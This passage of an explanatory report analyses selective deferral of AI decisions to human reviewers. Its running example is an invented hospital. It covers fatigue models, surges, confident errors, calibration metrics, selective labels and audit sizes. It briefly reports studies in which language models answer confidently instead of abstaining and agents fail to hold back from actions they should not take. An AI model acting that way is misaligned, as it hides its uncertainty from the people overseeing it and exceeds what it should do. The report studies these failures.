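where h is the number of cases at which she is halfway down and k sets how steep the fall is. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples has a start of 90 percent, a peak of 100 percent and a floor of 70 percent. In a session of 100 cases, those settings give the following accuracies:

| Cases already taken | 0 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
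|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 100% | 96% | 77% | 70% |

For each new case, FALCON's network receives the image and the current value of n, which rises by 1 only if the network defers the case. The network learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions. It receives a reward for each correct final answer and a penalty for deferring too many or too few cases. The penalty lets an operator set the coverage.

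Each deferral tires the reviewer for later ones, so the AI should sometimes keep a case that she is more likely to get right. Suppose she has taken 20 cases, so her accuracy is 96 percent, and will have taken 50 by the end of the session. The AI has an 85 percent chance of getting the next case right. Deferring it would raise that chance by 11 points, but would also push every later case one place down her accuracy curve. The total effect is the same as adding a case at the end of the session, when her accuracy is 77 percent. That is lower than the AI's 85 percent, so the AI should keep the case.

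In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the reviewer's chance of being right depends only on n. Her expected number of right answers in a session therefore depends on how many cases she gets, not on which ones or when. For a fixed number of deferrals, a system does best by deferring the cases the AI is most likely to get wrong, as Chow's rule does. Although Zhang and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, any advantage FALCON has at a given coverage probably comes from better identifying the AI's errors or from differences in training, not from giving the reviewer the hardest cases while she is fresh.

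Zhang and colleagues compared the method with four other deferral methods on everyday photographs, emotional photographs and two sets of microscope images. Averaged over all levels of coverage, it was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the best competitor. When they trained every method on a single pattern of fatigue, its lead on the everyday photographs was 0.8 points for reviewers who hardly tired and 5.0 points for those who tired quickly. The AI was right on only 65 percent of these photographs, so the tests are far from the case of an AI that is nearly always right.

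All the reviewers in these results are simulated. Zhang and colleagues also tried a curve based on the mammogram readers whose recalls fell from 78 to 66 percent, and FALCON again did best. But those radiologists supplied only the shape of the curve. The simulation still generated the answers, on a different set of images.

For this question, the counter's greatest weakness is that it adds 1 for every case, however hard. By this measure, deferral would cut the radiologist's daily load from 500 units to 50, but reading time would fall only from 475 minutes to 250. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that mental load varies with difficulty and plan to account for this. Until they do, FALCON can't be used to judge whether 50 hard scans are less tiring than 500 mixed ones.

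Mou and colleagues' system learns how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session, without assuming a particular curve, and can also use her recent record of right and wrong answers. It defers more when she is doing well and less when she isn't. Timing does matter here, because the simulated expert's accuracy depends on the hour and not on how many cases she has taken.

One test simulated experts from the accuracy curves of three people who had each labelled 200 simple photographs. With these simulated experts, the deferral system that accounted for time was between 0.9 and 3.3 points more accurate than one that ignored it. Replaying the people's actual answers gave gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance. The replay is better evidence than a pure simulation because real people find some pictures harder than others. But these people had labelled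 every picture in turn, so the replay can't show how they would have done on a deferred queue.

In another test, a simulated radiologist tired over the week in the same pattern as the trainees described above, with the decline exaggerated to make the methods easier to tell apart. The system's score for ranking X-rays with a given finding above those without it rose from 0.792 to 0.837, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

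Most of the gain comes from the learned daily pattern. Withholding all feedback on the expert's answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points in the photograph test. This is useful for cancer screening, where a hospital may wait months to learn whether a radiologist was right. Feedback matters more when someone has an unusually bad day, but the system gets it only on deferred cases. Mou and colleagues point out that once the system stops deferring to a tired expert, it can't detect that she has recovered. They also warn that records of experts' performance could be used to monitor individual workers, and that human oversight shrinks whenever the system rates the expert as unreliable.

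Both systems address fatigue, not underload, so a radiologist who got three scans a day would count as almost fully rested. In FALCON, having too few cases does no harm beyond a slightly worse start, and in Mou and colleagues' simulations the number of cases makes no difference.

### When many cases become uncertain at once

Under selective deferral, unlike universal review, the number of scans to read depends on how confident the AI is, so anything that makes the AI less confident creates work for reviewers. A new scanner, for example, could produce slightly different images and triple the share of scans that the AI defers.

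Suppose this happens at the hospital with 6,000 scans a day. For five days, the AI defers 1,800 scans a day and not 600, until engineers fix the problem. If every deferred scan takes five minutes, the outcome depends heavily on how many radiologists the hospital kept:

| | Twelve radiologists | Seven radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred scans they can read in a day | 1,152 | 672 |
| Unread scans after five days | 3,240 | 5,640 |
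| Working days needed to clear them | 6 | 78 |

The seven radiologists can handle the normal load, but they have so little spare time that one bad week takes almost four months to clear. This calculation may overstate the delay, because a scan that the AI defers only because of a new scanner may look ordinary to a radiologist. If each of the 1,200 extra scans takes 30 seconds to read, the seven fall behind by only four hours a day and catch up within four days of the repair, while the twelve don't fall behind at all.

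When a backlog grows, the hospital can make patients wait, hurry its radiologists or let the AI decide more cases. The queue-aware algorithms described earlier automatically let the AI decide more. That is reasonable when the backlog comes from a rush of ordinary cases, but much riskier when it comes from the AI's uncertainty, because the system would then decide more cases alone on the images least familiar to it.

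Surges are also hard on the people who work through them. In *Effects of warned and unwarned demand transitions on vigilance performance and stress* (2008), Helton, Shaw and colleagues changed the demands of a laboratory vigilance task partway through. Overall performance stayed the same but became more variable, and people reported more distress. Warning them made no difference to overall performance and did not prevent the distress. A hospital's radiologists could therefore maintain their average accuracy in a surge while the quality of individual patients' readings becomes less predictable.

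Spare staff are the most obvious protection against a surge, but they bring back the idle hours. The hospital could have radiologists spend those hours reading scans that the AI has already decided, and stop when a surge comes. If it kept all twelve radiologists, they would have time to read every scan, which would be universal review again. With nine, it would have 22 spare hours on a normal day, enough to read about half of the automated scans.

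## Errors the AI makes with high confidence

The hospital's AI is wrong on 30 of every 9,000 scans it decides alone, and many of the scans it decides alone will go unread unless the hospital keeps all twelve radiologists. The deferral rule uses only the confidence score, so it cannot catch confident errors, which are wrong answers that scored too high to be deferred. More skilful or alert radiologists would not catch them either, because the rule never sends them these scans. The score usually comes from the same network as the answer, so whatever caused the wrong answer may also have raised the score.

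### Measuring calibration

The scores themselves seem to offer an estimate of how many such errors to expect. If they are calibrated, 1,000 scans with a score of 0.999 should contain one error. Researchers usually check this with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the cases into bands by score, and in each band they take the gap between the average score and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

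ECE = sum over bands of (cases in band / all cases) × |average score − share right|

The hospital's scans might look like this:

| Score | Scans | Average score | Wrong answers | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.90 | 200 | 0.750 | 30 | 0.850 | 0.100 | 0.0020 |
| 0.90 to 0.98 | 800 | 0.950 | 40 | 0.950 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.98 | 9,000 | 0.999 | 30 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.0021 |

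The ECE looks excellent at about 0.004, even though the automated scans contain 30 errors and the scores in the top band imply only 9. When an AI is nearly always right, most cases fall in the top band, where even three times the expected number of errors barely changes the ECE.

The result also depends on the choice of bands, a weakness that ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*. If the hospital put all 10,000 scans into one band, the average score would be 0.9901 and the share of correct answers would be 0.99. The ECE would fall to 0.0001, because scores that are too low in one part of the range would cancel out scores that are too high in another.

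### A calibrated score can be useless for deferral

Suppose a different AI is right on 99 percent of scans and gives every scan a score of 0.99. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but the hospital cannot use its scores to choose which scans to defer. If the hospital picked 1,000 scans at random, they would contain about 10 of the 100 errors.

Deferral depends on how well the AI's scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Researchers often measure this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score that never varies has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. The hospital's AI has an AUROC of about 0.81 if scans in the same band count as tied, but 30 of its 100 errors are still not deferred.

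A badly calibrated score can rank cases well. If a programmer halved every score at the hospital, the expected calibration error (ECE) would rise to about 0.5, but a threshold of 0.49 would defer the same scans that 0.98 did before. A hospital that sets its threshold by counting errors on labelled scans would therefore get the same results with the halved scores.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to pick open geometry problems that it had at least an even chance of solving. The model gave each problem a probability of success and then attempted it. Its average probability for the 87 valid problems was 62 percent, but it solved only nine of them, or 10 percent. The expected calibration error was 0.51. The model's probabilities still ranked the problems better than chance, with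 an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75 percent or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. Nine successes are too few to measure the ranking precisely, especially as several of them used the same method.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) finds that rescaling confidence scores does little for deferral because it usually leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. In an example from *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, made 554 choices and was right 53 percent of the time, with an average score of 97 percent. Rescaling cut the ECE from 0.44 to 0.16, while the AUROC went from 0.64 to 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance. A buyer who compared only the ECEs would think the rescaled model was much better at choosing cases for review. According to *Confidence Comes from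 Experience* (2026), some calibration methods reach an ECE near zero by making the scores more alike, which brings them close to the AI that gives every scan 0.99.

### When deferral removes more errors than full review

The most important quantity for the hospital is s, the share of the AI's errors that are in the deferred queue. Let N be the number of cases, E the number of AI errors and D the number of deferred cases. Reviewers correct a fraction c of the errors they see and change a fraction w of the right answers to wrong ones. These fractions may differ between deferral (c_d and w_d) and full review (c_f and w_f).

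Under deferral, the reviewer sees sE errors and D − sE right answers. Under full review, she sees all E errors and all N − E right answers. Deferral therefore removes more errors, after subtracting the new ones, when

s E c_d − w_d (D − sE) > E c_f − w_f (N − E)

In the invented hospital, N is 10,000, E is 100, D is 1,000 and s is 0.7. Suppose that, under either deferral or full review, the radiologist corrects 60 percent of the errors she sees and makes one in 500 correct answers wrong. Deferral then removes a net 42 − 1.9 = 40.1 errors, and full review removes 60 − 19.8 = 40.2. The results are almost equal, though she reads only a tenth of the scans under deferral.

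Deferral might also change how she reads. Suppose the queue makes her more attentive, so that she corrects 80 percent of the errors in it, but the scans are harder and she spoils one right answer in 100. Full review still removes 40.2 errors. The result for deferral then depends on s:

| Share of errors deferred (s) | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
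| 0.9 | 72 | 9.1 | 62.9 |
| 0.7 | 56 | 9.3 | 46.7 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 9.5 | 30.5 |
| 0.3 | 24 | 9.7 | 14.3 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 9.9 | −1.9 |

In the last row, the score is no better than a random draw, and the radiologist does slightly more harm than good. Rearranging the inequality gives the value of s at which the two designs are equal:

s = (E c_f − w_f (N − E) + w_d D) / (E (c_d + w_d))

Here this is 50.2/81, or 0.62. If the radiologist were more careful under full review and spoiled only one right answer in 5,000, deferral would need an s of 0.84 to match her. If monotony led her to correct 20 percent of errors and spoil one right answer in 2,000, an s of 0.31 would be enough. The case for deferral is therefore strongest where full review works badly. A hospital can't know which of these figures applies unless it has measured how well its reviewers perform.

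It can't estimate s from the deferred queue either, because s depends on errors that nobody has seen. To estimate s, someone has to read a sample of the automated scans.

Deferring more scans raises s, but it also leads the radiologist to change more right answers to wrong ones. Another 1,000 scans with the average error rate of the automated ones would contain about three errors. At the rates in the table, the radiologist would correct two or three of them and change ten right answers to wrong ones. The scans just above the threshold probably contain more errors than average, but reviewing them would do more good than harm only if their error rate were at least about four times the average.

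The overall s also doesn't distinguish the most serious errors from the rest. Of the AI's 100 errors, 40 are missed cancers and 60 are false alarms. If the hospital deferred 50 of the false alarms but only 20 of the missed cancers, s would still be 0.7, though half of the missed cancers would go unreviewed.

### How errors come to have high scores

A new scanner can make the AI less accurate without lowering its confidence scores. The radiologist would notice a drop in confidence because she would receive many more scans, but she can't detect this change from her queue. Suppose the scanner adds 60 errors, all with scores above 0.98. The AI now makes 160 errors, and s falls from 0.7 to 0.44, but the queue still holds 1,000 scans with 70 errors. After her review, 113 errors remain, compared with 84 if she reviewed every scan and still corrected 60 percent of all errors.

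*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* treats such a shift in the data as a separate source of loss, which requires training that holds up when conditions change. Retraining on new cases is difficult because the reviewers' decisions cover only the deferred ones. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) add that some decisions prevent the outcomes that would show they were wrong. A bank can discover that a payment it approved was fraudulent, but if its AI confidently declines an honest payment, the payment never goes through and no record shows that the AI was wrong.

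Mistakes in the training labels can also produce confident errors. If the doctors who labelled the training scans regularly mistook one subtle kind of cancer for healthy tissue, the AI learns to call it healthy with high confidence. A test that uses labels from the same doctors would count these answers as right, so both the ECE and a threshold set on measured errors would look better than they should. To find these errors, the hospital needs an independent source of truth, such as biopsies or diagnoses made years later.

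People may also cause errors deliberately. Leitão and colleagues mention fraudsters who change their methods in response to detection. Under full review, a fraudster has to get past both the AI and an analyst. Under deferral, a payment that the AI scores as safe enough never reaches the analyst, so attackers have a reason to look for payments that get such scores. The errors they cause will then be ones the AI makes with high confidence, and an s measured before they adapted will be too high.

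### Groups for whom deferral does less

AI systems also make confident errors on rare groups of cases. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested neural networks on five sets of images and texts. In each set, a misleading feature usually accompanied the right answer. In one set of chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often had a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. A network can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

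As the networks decided fewer cases, their average accuracy on those cases rose in all five datasets. Accuracy for the worst-performing group rose less or even fell. In a dataset of sentence pairs, when the network decided only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent for the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent for the next worst. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the network decided fewer cases.

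Jones and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call the margin. It equals the AI's confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong, so a confident error has a large negative margin. Deferral removes the cases with margins near zero. Suppose each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the AI defers every case with a margin between −1 and 1:

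| Group's average margin | Accuracy without deferral | Share the AI decides | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 33% | 65% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 38% | 18% |

Deferral helps the first group most. It harms the third because the AI gets most of that group's cases wrong (their margins are negative), so the cases it keeps are mainly confident errors. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions that includes bell curves, a group's accuracy without deferral determines whether deferral raises or lowers its accuracy.

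These figures cover only the cases that the AI decides. A good reviewer could narrow the final gap between groups by correcting errors in the deferred cases, but she can't correct those the AI makes with high confidence.

Jones and colleagues tested a remedy in which they trained networks to be about equally accurate for every group before any deferral. Deferral then improved accuracy for each group. The method requires knowing which group every training case belongs to, and a hospital may not have recorded whether a patient had a chest tube.

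Later work has addressed this warning unevenly. Leitão and colleagues cite it as evidence that designers who ignore fairness can make existing biases worse. They note that Madras and colleagues had already added a penalty for unequal error rates to learning to defer, but that Mozannar and Sontag's method left fairness out. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* found that calibration improves the ranking meaningfully only when it uses features of the case as well as the score. In principle, such a method could learn that a score of 0.99 is less reliable for patients without a chest tube.

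### What confidence means in a language model

An image classifier produces a confidence score with its answer, but with a language model, developers have to choose where the score comes from. They can use the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer (the token probability) or ask the model to state its confidence as a number. They can also measure agreement across repeated answers, as Saketos and colleagues did, or across answers given under varied instructions.

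Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, compared these options on a task in which a model picks the better of two texts, and a majority of human judges determines the right answer. Their own method gives the model sample choices from one human judge at a time, so that it imitates five different judges, and then averages the results. They also ran it with random labels in place of the judges' real choices. The table shows results for GPT-4-turbo, then a leading model:

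| Source of confidence | ECE, chatbot replies | AUROC, chatbot replies | ECE, summaries | AUROC, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Agreement, random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Agreement, real judges' choices | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

Stated confidence ranked the answers barely better than chance. Agreement ranked them best, but for chatbot replies, random labels achieved most of the same improvement, so most of it came just from varying the instructions.

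Jung and colleagues also show that confidence scores can be unreliable when used directly as thresholds. They wanted the system to agree with people on 90 percent of the summaries it decided. When they set the threshold at 0.9, GPT-4-turbo met that target in 42 percent of 1,000 random divisions of the data. Choosing the lowest threshold that met the target on 500 labelled cases raised this only to 47.5 percent. A threshold that allowed for chance variation, applied to a chain of three models, met the target in 90.8 percent of the divisions, but the models then decided only 56 percent of the summaries.

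Newer models vary widely in how well their stated confidence identifies their errors. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models answer 41 questions about invented financial documents three times each. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 83 percent of its 123 answers and gave every answer a confidence of at least 90 out of 100. A threshold of 90 would have deferred none of them, so all 21 errors would have gone through. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, gave 26 answers a confidence below 90, including 8 of its 13 errors. The same threshold would have deferred 21 percent of its answers, with an s of about 0.6.

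This is a small test, and Sánchez found that his automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong. Differences within the 90 to 100 range might also have partly ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. But the contrast between the models shows why an operator should measure s again whenever it changes models, even if the new one is about as accurate.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* reports more encouraging results. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, setting aside the tenth of tasks with the lowest confidence raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash from 80.5 to 89.2 percent. Nearly every task set aside must have been a failure, and these made up about half of all failures. How well confidence separated successes from failures varied with the work, however. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.70 to 0.94 across three sets of results.

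In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and graded their stated confidence using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25 percent would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, while the best two scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. But a low Brier score does not guarantee a useful ranking of cases. The AI that gives every scan 0.99 and is right 99 percent of the time would score 0.0099, far better than any of these models, even though it ranks all scans equally.

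### Reasoning and the willingness to abstain

A developer could rely on the model to say when it doesn't know, instead of using a confidence score. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, such as mathematics problems with a necessary fact removed. Two models trained to reason at length before answering abstained 24 percent less often on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. Letting them reason longer made their answers to ordinary questions more accurate, but their abstention stayed the same or got worse.

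The models' written reasoning often expressed doubts that were missing from the final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards definite answers, because most problems used to train reasoning have them. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models detect internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain.

These models are old, and results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed, but more recent evidence still gives little reason to expect that progress alone will solve the problem. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports that more reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 less likely to abstain when it should have questioned the instructions for a robot. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether AI agents hold back from actions they should not take. It counted only tasks that the agent could complete in their ordinary version. GPT-5 held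 back 66.5 percent of the time and the later GPT-5.5 59.8 percent, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached 77.6 percent.

By contrast, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5's stated confidence was more accurate with standard or high reasoning effort than with low effort. The two findings are compatible, because a model can estimate its chances of being right better after reasoning and still give a definite answer when nobody asks for the estimate. For selective deferral, this favours asking the model for a numerical confidence estimate every time, or at least giving it an explicit option not to answer.

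*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" to questions about scientific data. Claude Opus 5.5, among the strongest models available, never chose this option when the data were present, and chose it 59 percent of the time when the researchers had removed them. The option gives a deferral system a useful signal, but the model still answered about four in ten of the questions that lacked the necessary data.

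### Whether a reviewer would have caught them

Defenders of selective deferral reply that reviewers who check every case also miss confident errors, because people tend to accept an AI's answer when it is confident. Some evidence supports this. The fact-checkers described earlier spent less time on statements when the AI was certain, and the Swedish mammogram readers dropped some correct suspicions after seeing an AI's advice.

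The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues offers a rough test. On the conditions where the AI was mostly wrong, clinicians were right 50 percent of the time when they saw its predictions and 55 percent when the researchers withheld them. The researchers withheld every wrong prediction, but a real system of selective deferral would fail to defer some, and the AI's wrong answer would then be final. If clinicians are right on 55 percent of the errors that reach them and nobody corrects the rest, the system has to defer about 91 percent of the AI's errors to match the 50 percent under full review. If it defers only 70 percent of them, as the hospital's system does (s = 0.7), about 39 percent of these decisions would be right.

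The calculation leaves out correct answers that reviewers change to wrong ones, and the difference between 50 and 55 percent is uncertain. It may also overstate the benefit of full review, because half of the patients whom clinicians treated with AI had at least one prediction likely to mislead. That would make clinicians more suspicious than a radiologist who sees one error in 100 scans. Training also seems to matter. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points among physicians and by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, although this comparison was exploratory.

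If a radiologist accepts every confident answer, as the defenders say reviewers do, she leaves all 30 errors and all 8,970 right answers unchanged. Full review and deferral then give the same results on those scans, and deferral saves the 75 hours it would take to read them. The defenders' argument is therefore a good reason not to pay for full review, but it doesn't show that the 30 errors are any less harmful to the patients.

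Under full review, the hospital could also have the radiologist record her own reading before she sees the AI's answer. The AI's confidence could not sway that reading, though she would still find many of the same scans hard.

The defenders' reply is weakest when the AI keeps making the same mistake. A radiologist who reads every scan might accept the AI's first few errors on images from a new scanner, then notice after a week that something is wrong with those images. Under selective deferral, she would never see the images if the AI's confidence scores stayed high.

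## What reviewers lose when routine cases disappear, and how audits can restore it

A radiologist who reads every scan leaves a record of how often she disagrees with the AI on clear cases. She also sees how the AI behaves when it is confident, and she keeps seeing ordinary healthy tissue. Selective deferral removes all of this. Having people audit a random sample of the automated cases can restore some of it, but the sample has to be larger than one might guess.

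### Outcomes that nobody records

Statisticians call the first gap the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as an example. If the judge doesn't release a defendant, the court never learns whether he would have failed to return, so the defendants with known outcomes aren't a random sample. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same difficulty at a company that made small loans and had repayment records only for those its officers had approved. He could check the AI's judgment when it would have refused one of those loans, but not when it would have approved an applicant the officers had turned down.

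Without the missing outcomes, D'Amour explains, an evaluator can only put bounds on an AI's performance, by assuming first that every unobserved case went well and then that every one went badly. For the invented hospital, these bounds are too wide to be useful. It knows that the AI was wrong on 70 deferred scans but has no outcomes for the 9,000 that were not deferred, so the AI's overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.7 to 90.7 percent. The upper figure is implausible, but the hospital's only evidence against it is a test on scans from before deferral began.

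Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid the problem in court data by using differences between judges, since lenient judges release defendants whom stricter ones would have jailed. A fixed confidence threshold provides no such differences. If the hospital switched its threshold between 0.98 and 0.995 from day to day, it would get labels for scans with confidence between those values, but none for scans above 0.995.

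The lack of reviewer answers on routine cases also affects retraining. Learning to defer needs a reviewer's answer for every training case. According to Leitão and colleagues, Mozannar and Sontag suggest filling in the missing answers with a model of how reviewers behave on the cases they did decide. This fails when those cases differ systematically from the others, as deferred cases do. A hospital that starts with a simple confidence threshold therefore can't later rely on its own records to train a better deferral rule.

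De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that the usual statistical corrections assume every case had some chance of getting a label. They think this is rarely reasonable under selective labels. It is false under a fixed threshold, because the automated cases have no chance of getting one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same assumption for its exact estimates, and also assumes that the choice of which cases to label doesn't depend on unrecorded information. The second assumption can fail when a judge acts on something they notice in court that nobody writes down. A random audit meets both assumptions by design, because the hospital sets each scan's chance of selection and a random number generator picks the scans.

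Saketos and colleagues use a pessimistic estimate of accuracy, which also yields labels because it keeps the system deferring at first. If the system expects 50,000 questions and the experts have confirmed all n of the model's answers so far, the estimate is e^(−13.2/n). The estimate exceeds 98 percent only after about 650 correct answers in a row.

After that, as long as the threshold stays at 98 percent, the system stops deferring such questions and gets no more labels for them. The method assumes that the model's accuracy at each level never changes, so it would not detect a later fall in accuracy. An audit doesn't need that assumption because it continues as long as the AI decides cases alone.

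### What reviewers come to believe about the AI

Reviewers of a deferred queue see only the cases where the AI is unsure. Their ability to judge its reliability on other cases depends on how people learn what a confidence score means. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) studied this with 200 people recruited online. Each participant watched moving coloured dots for one second, saw the AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. After every answer, they were told whether they were correct.

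The AI was right half the time, but its confidence scores differed between groups:

| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers model the learning with two numbers. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is a participant's estimate of the chance that it is right, then

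log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

where b is general trust in the AI and w is how much weight the person gives to its confidence. Participants began with a b of about 0.6, which means they thought the AI was right about 65 percent of the time when it claimed 50 percent. After each trial, both numbers moved in proportion to the gap between v and what actually happened. In the group with reversed confidence, 44 percent of participants never learned the pattern, and most of these people ended up ignoring the scores.

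The radiologist never learns the outcomes of the automated scans, so nothing corrects her estimate of the AI's accuracy on them. She could still extrapolate from the scans in her queue. In the table of scores given earlier, the AI was right on 85 percent of scans with an average score of 0.75 and on 95 percent of those with an average of 0.95. If she learned this relation perfectly, b would be about 1.0 and w about 0.66. The formula would predict an accuracy of 99.6 percent at a score of 0.999, or about 35 errors in 9,000 automated scans, which is close to the actual 30.

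But suppose the new scanner described earlier adds 60 errors with high scores. Her queue wouldn't change, so she would still expect 35 errors when there are 90. A less careful colleague might assume that the AI is right on 93 percent of all scans, as it is in the queue, and expect 630. Learning was also much easier in the experiment than it would be in a hospital. Li and Steyvers expect it to be harder when people find out the correct answer late or never.

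A radiologist's mistaken view of the AI matters when managers ask her whether it is ready to decide more scans alone, or when she is supposed to notice that something has gone wrong. It does no direct harm to the patients whose scans the AI already decides alone, since she has no say in those.

### Losing practice on ordinary cases

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, argued in 1983 that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. In the hospital, a radiologist or trainee who used to see 9,800 healthy patients now sees 880, all of whom looked unusual to the AI. She may slowly lose her sense of how much healthy tissue varies.

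Some evidence suggests that people learn from ordinary cases. In X-ray images of baggage, objects overlap, look partly transparent and take their colour from their density, so even harmless things look unfamiliar. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports that people became better at detecting threats after training with no target to search for.

Recent studies of lost skill come mainly from colonoscopy, where an AI marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites a before-and-after study of doctors working without AI. They found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4 percent afterward. Sánchez treats this as a signal that needs testing, because other changes over the same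 period could have caused the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested the question with 13 Norwegian doctors and 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without the AI, then with it, then without it again. These are the shares of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

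| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no reliable change between the first and last periods in either group, so the doctors don't seem to have lost skill or learned from the AI. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall of about five percentage points, and some of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last period. All the doctors went through the periods in the same order, so ordinary learning on the job could have hidden a loss.

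Both studies are about AI assistance, not deferral. The doctors still examined every patient themselves, whereas selective deferral would have taken away most of their patients. They could lose more skill that way than with an AI that only marks polyps. They could also lose less, since radiologists who must judge hard scans without a trustworthy answer from the AI get plenty of practice at the hardest part of their work. We can't tell from either study which effect would be larger.

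### How many cases to audit

Suppose the hospital has someone read 300 of its 9,000 automated scans each month. The AI is wrong on about one in 300, so the sample contains one error on average. It contains none about 37 percent of the time, because (299/300)^300 is about 0.37. An audit is therefore quite likely to find no errors even when 30 patients a month get a wrong answer.

A clean audit, meaning one that finds no errors, gives an upper limit on the error rate. If the rate is p, a sample of n scans is clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. A clean audit of 300 scans gives a limit of 1 percent, which is no lower than the AI's error rate on all scans before deferral began. Lowering the limit to 0.33 percent takes about 900 clean scans.

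The audit would cover 900 scans a month, almost as many as the roughly 1,000 in the radiologist's deferred queue. If checking an automated scan takes 30 seconds and reading a deferred one takes five minutes, the audit would take seven and a half hours a month, compared with 83 for the queue. If the auditor also spent five minutes on each scan, the audit would take 75 hours.

At the AI's true error rate, though, 900 scans contain three errors on average, and finding three is consistent with anywhere from about 6 to 87 errors among the 9,000. The share of errors that the AI defers, s in the previous section, could then be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.92. Deferral needed an s of about 0.6 to match full review in that section's example, so one month's audit isn't enough to tell which design is better. After a year at the same rate, with 36 errors in 10,800 audited scans, the range narrows to between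 21 and 42 errors a month, as long as the AI and the patients haven't changed.

Noticing a sudden change takes fewer scans than measuring a small rate precisely. Suppose the new scanner raises the number of confident errors from 30 a month to 90, and the hospital investigates whenever an audit turns up more errors than chance would easily explain:

| Monthly audit | Errors expected, before and after | Investigate at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing in the first month |
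|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 scans | 1 and 3 | 4 or more | 2% | 35% |
| 900 scans | 3 and 9 | 7 or more | 3% | 79% |
| 900 scans, auditor catches 60% of errors | 1.8 and 5.4 | 5 or more | 4% | 63% |

Audits are much weaker as a source of training data. The larger audit gives the hospital 900 new labels a month, but only about three correct an error by the AI, and those are the labels it could learn the most from.

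### Looking harder where errors are likely

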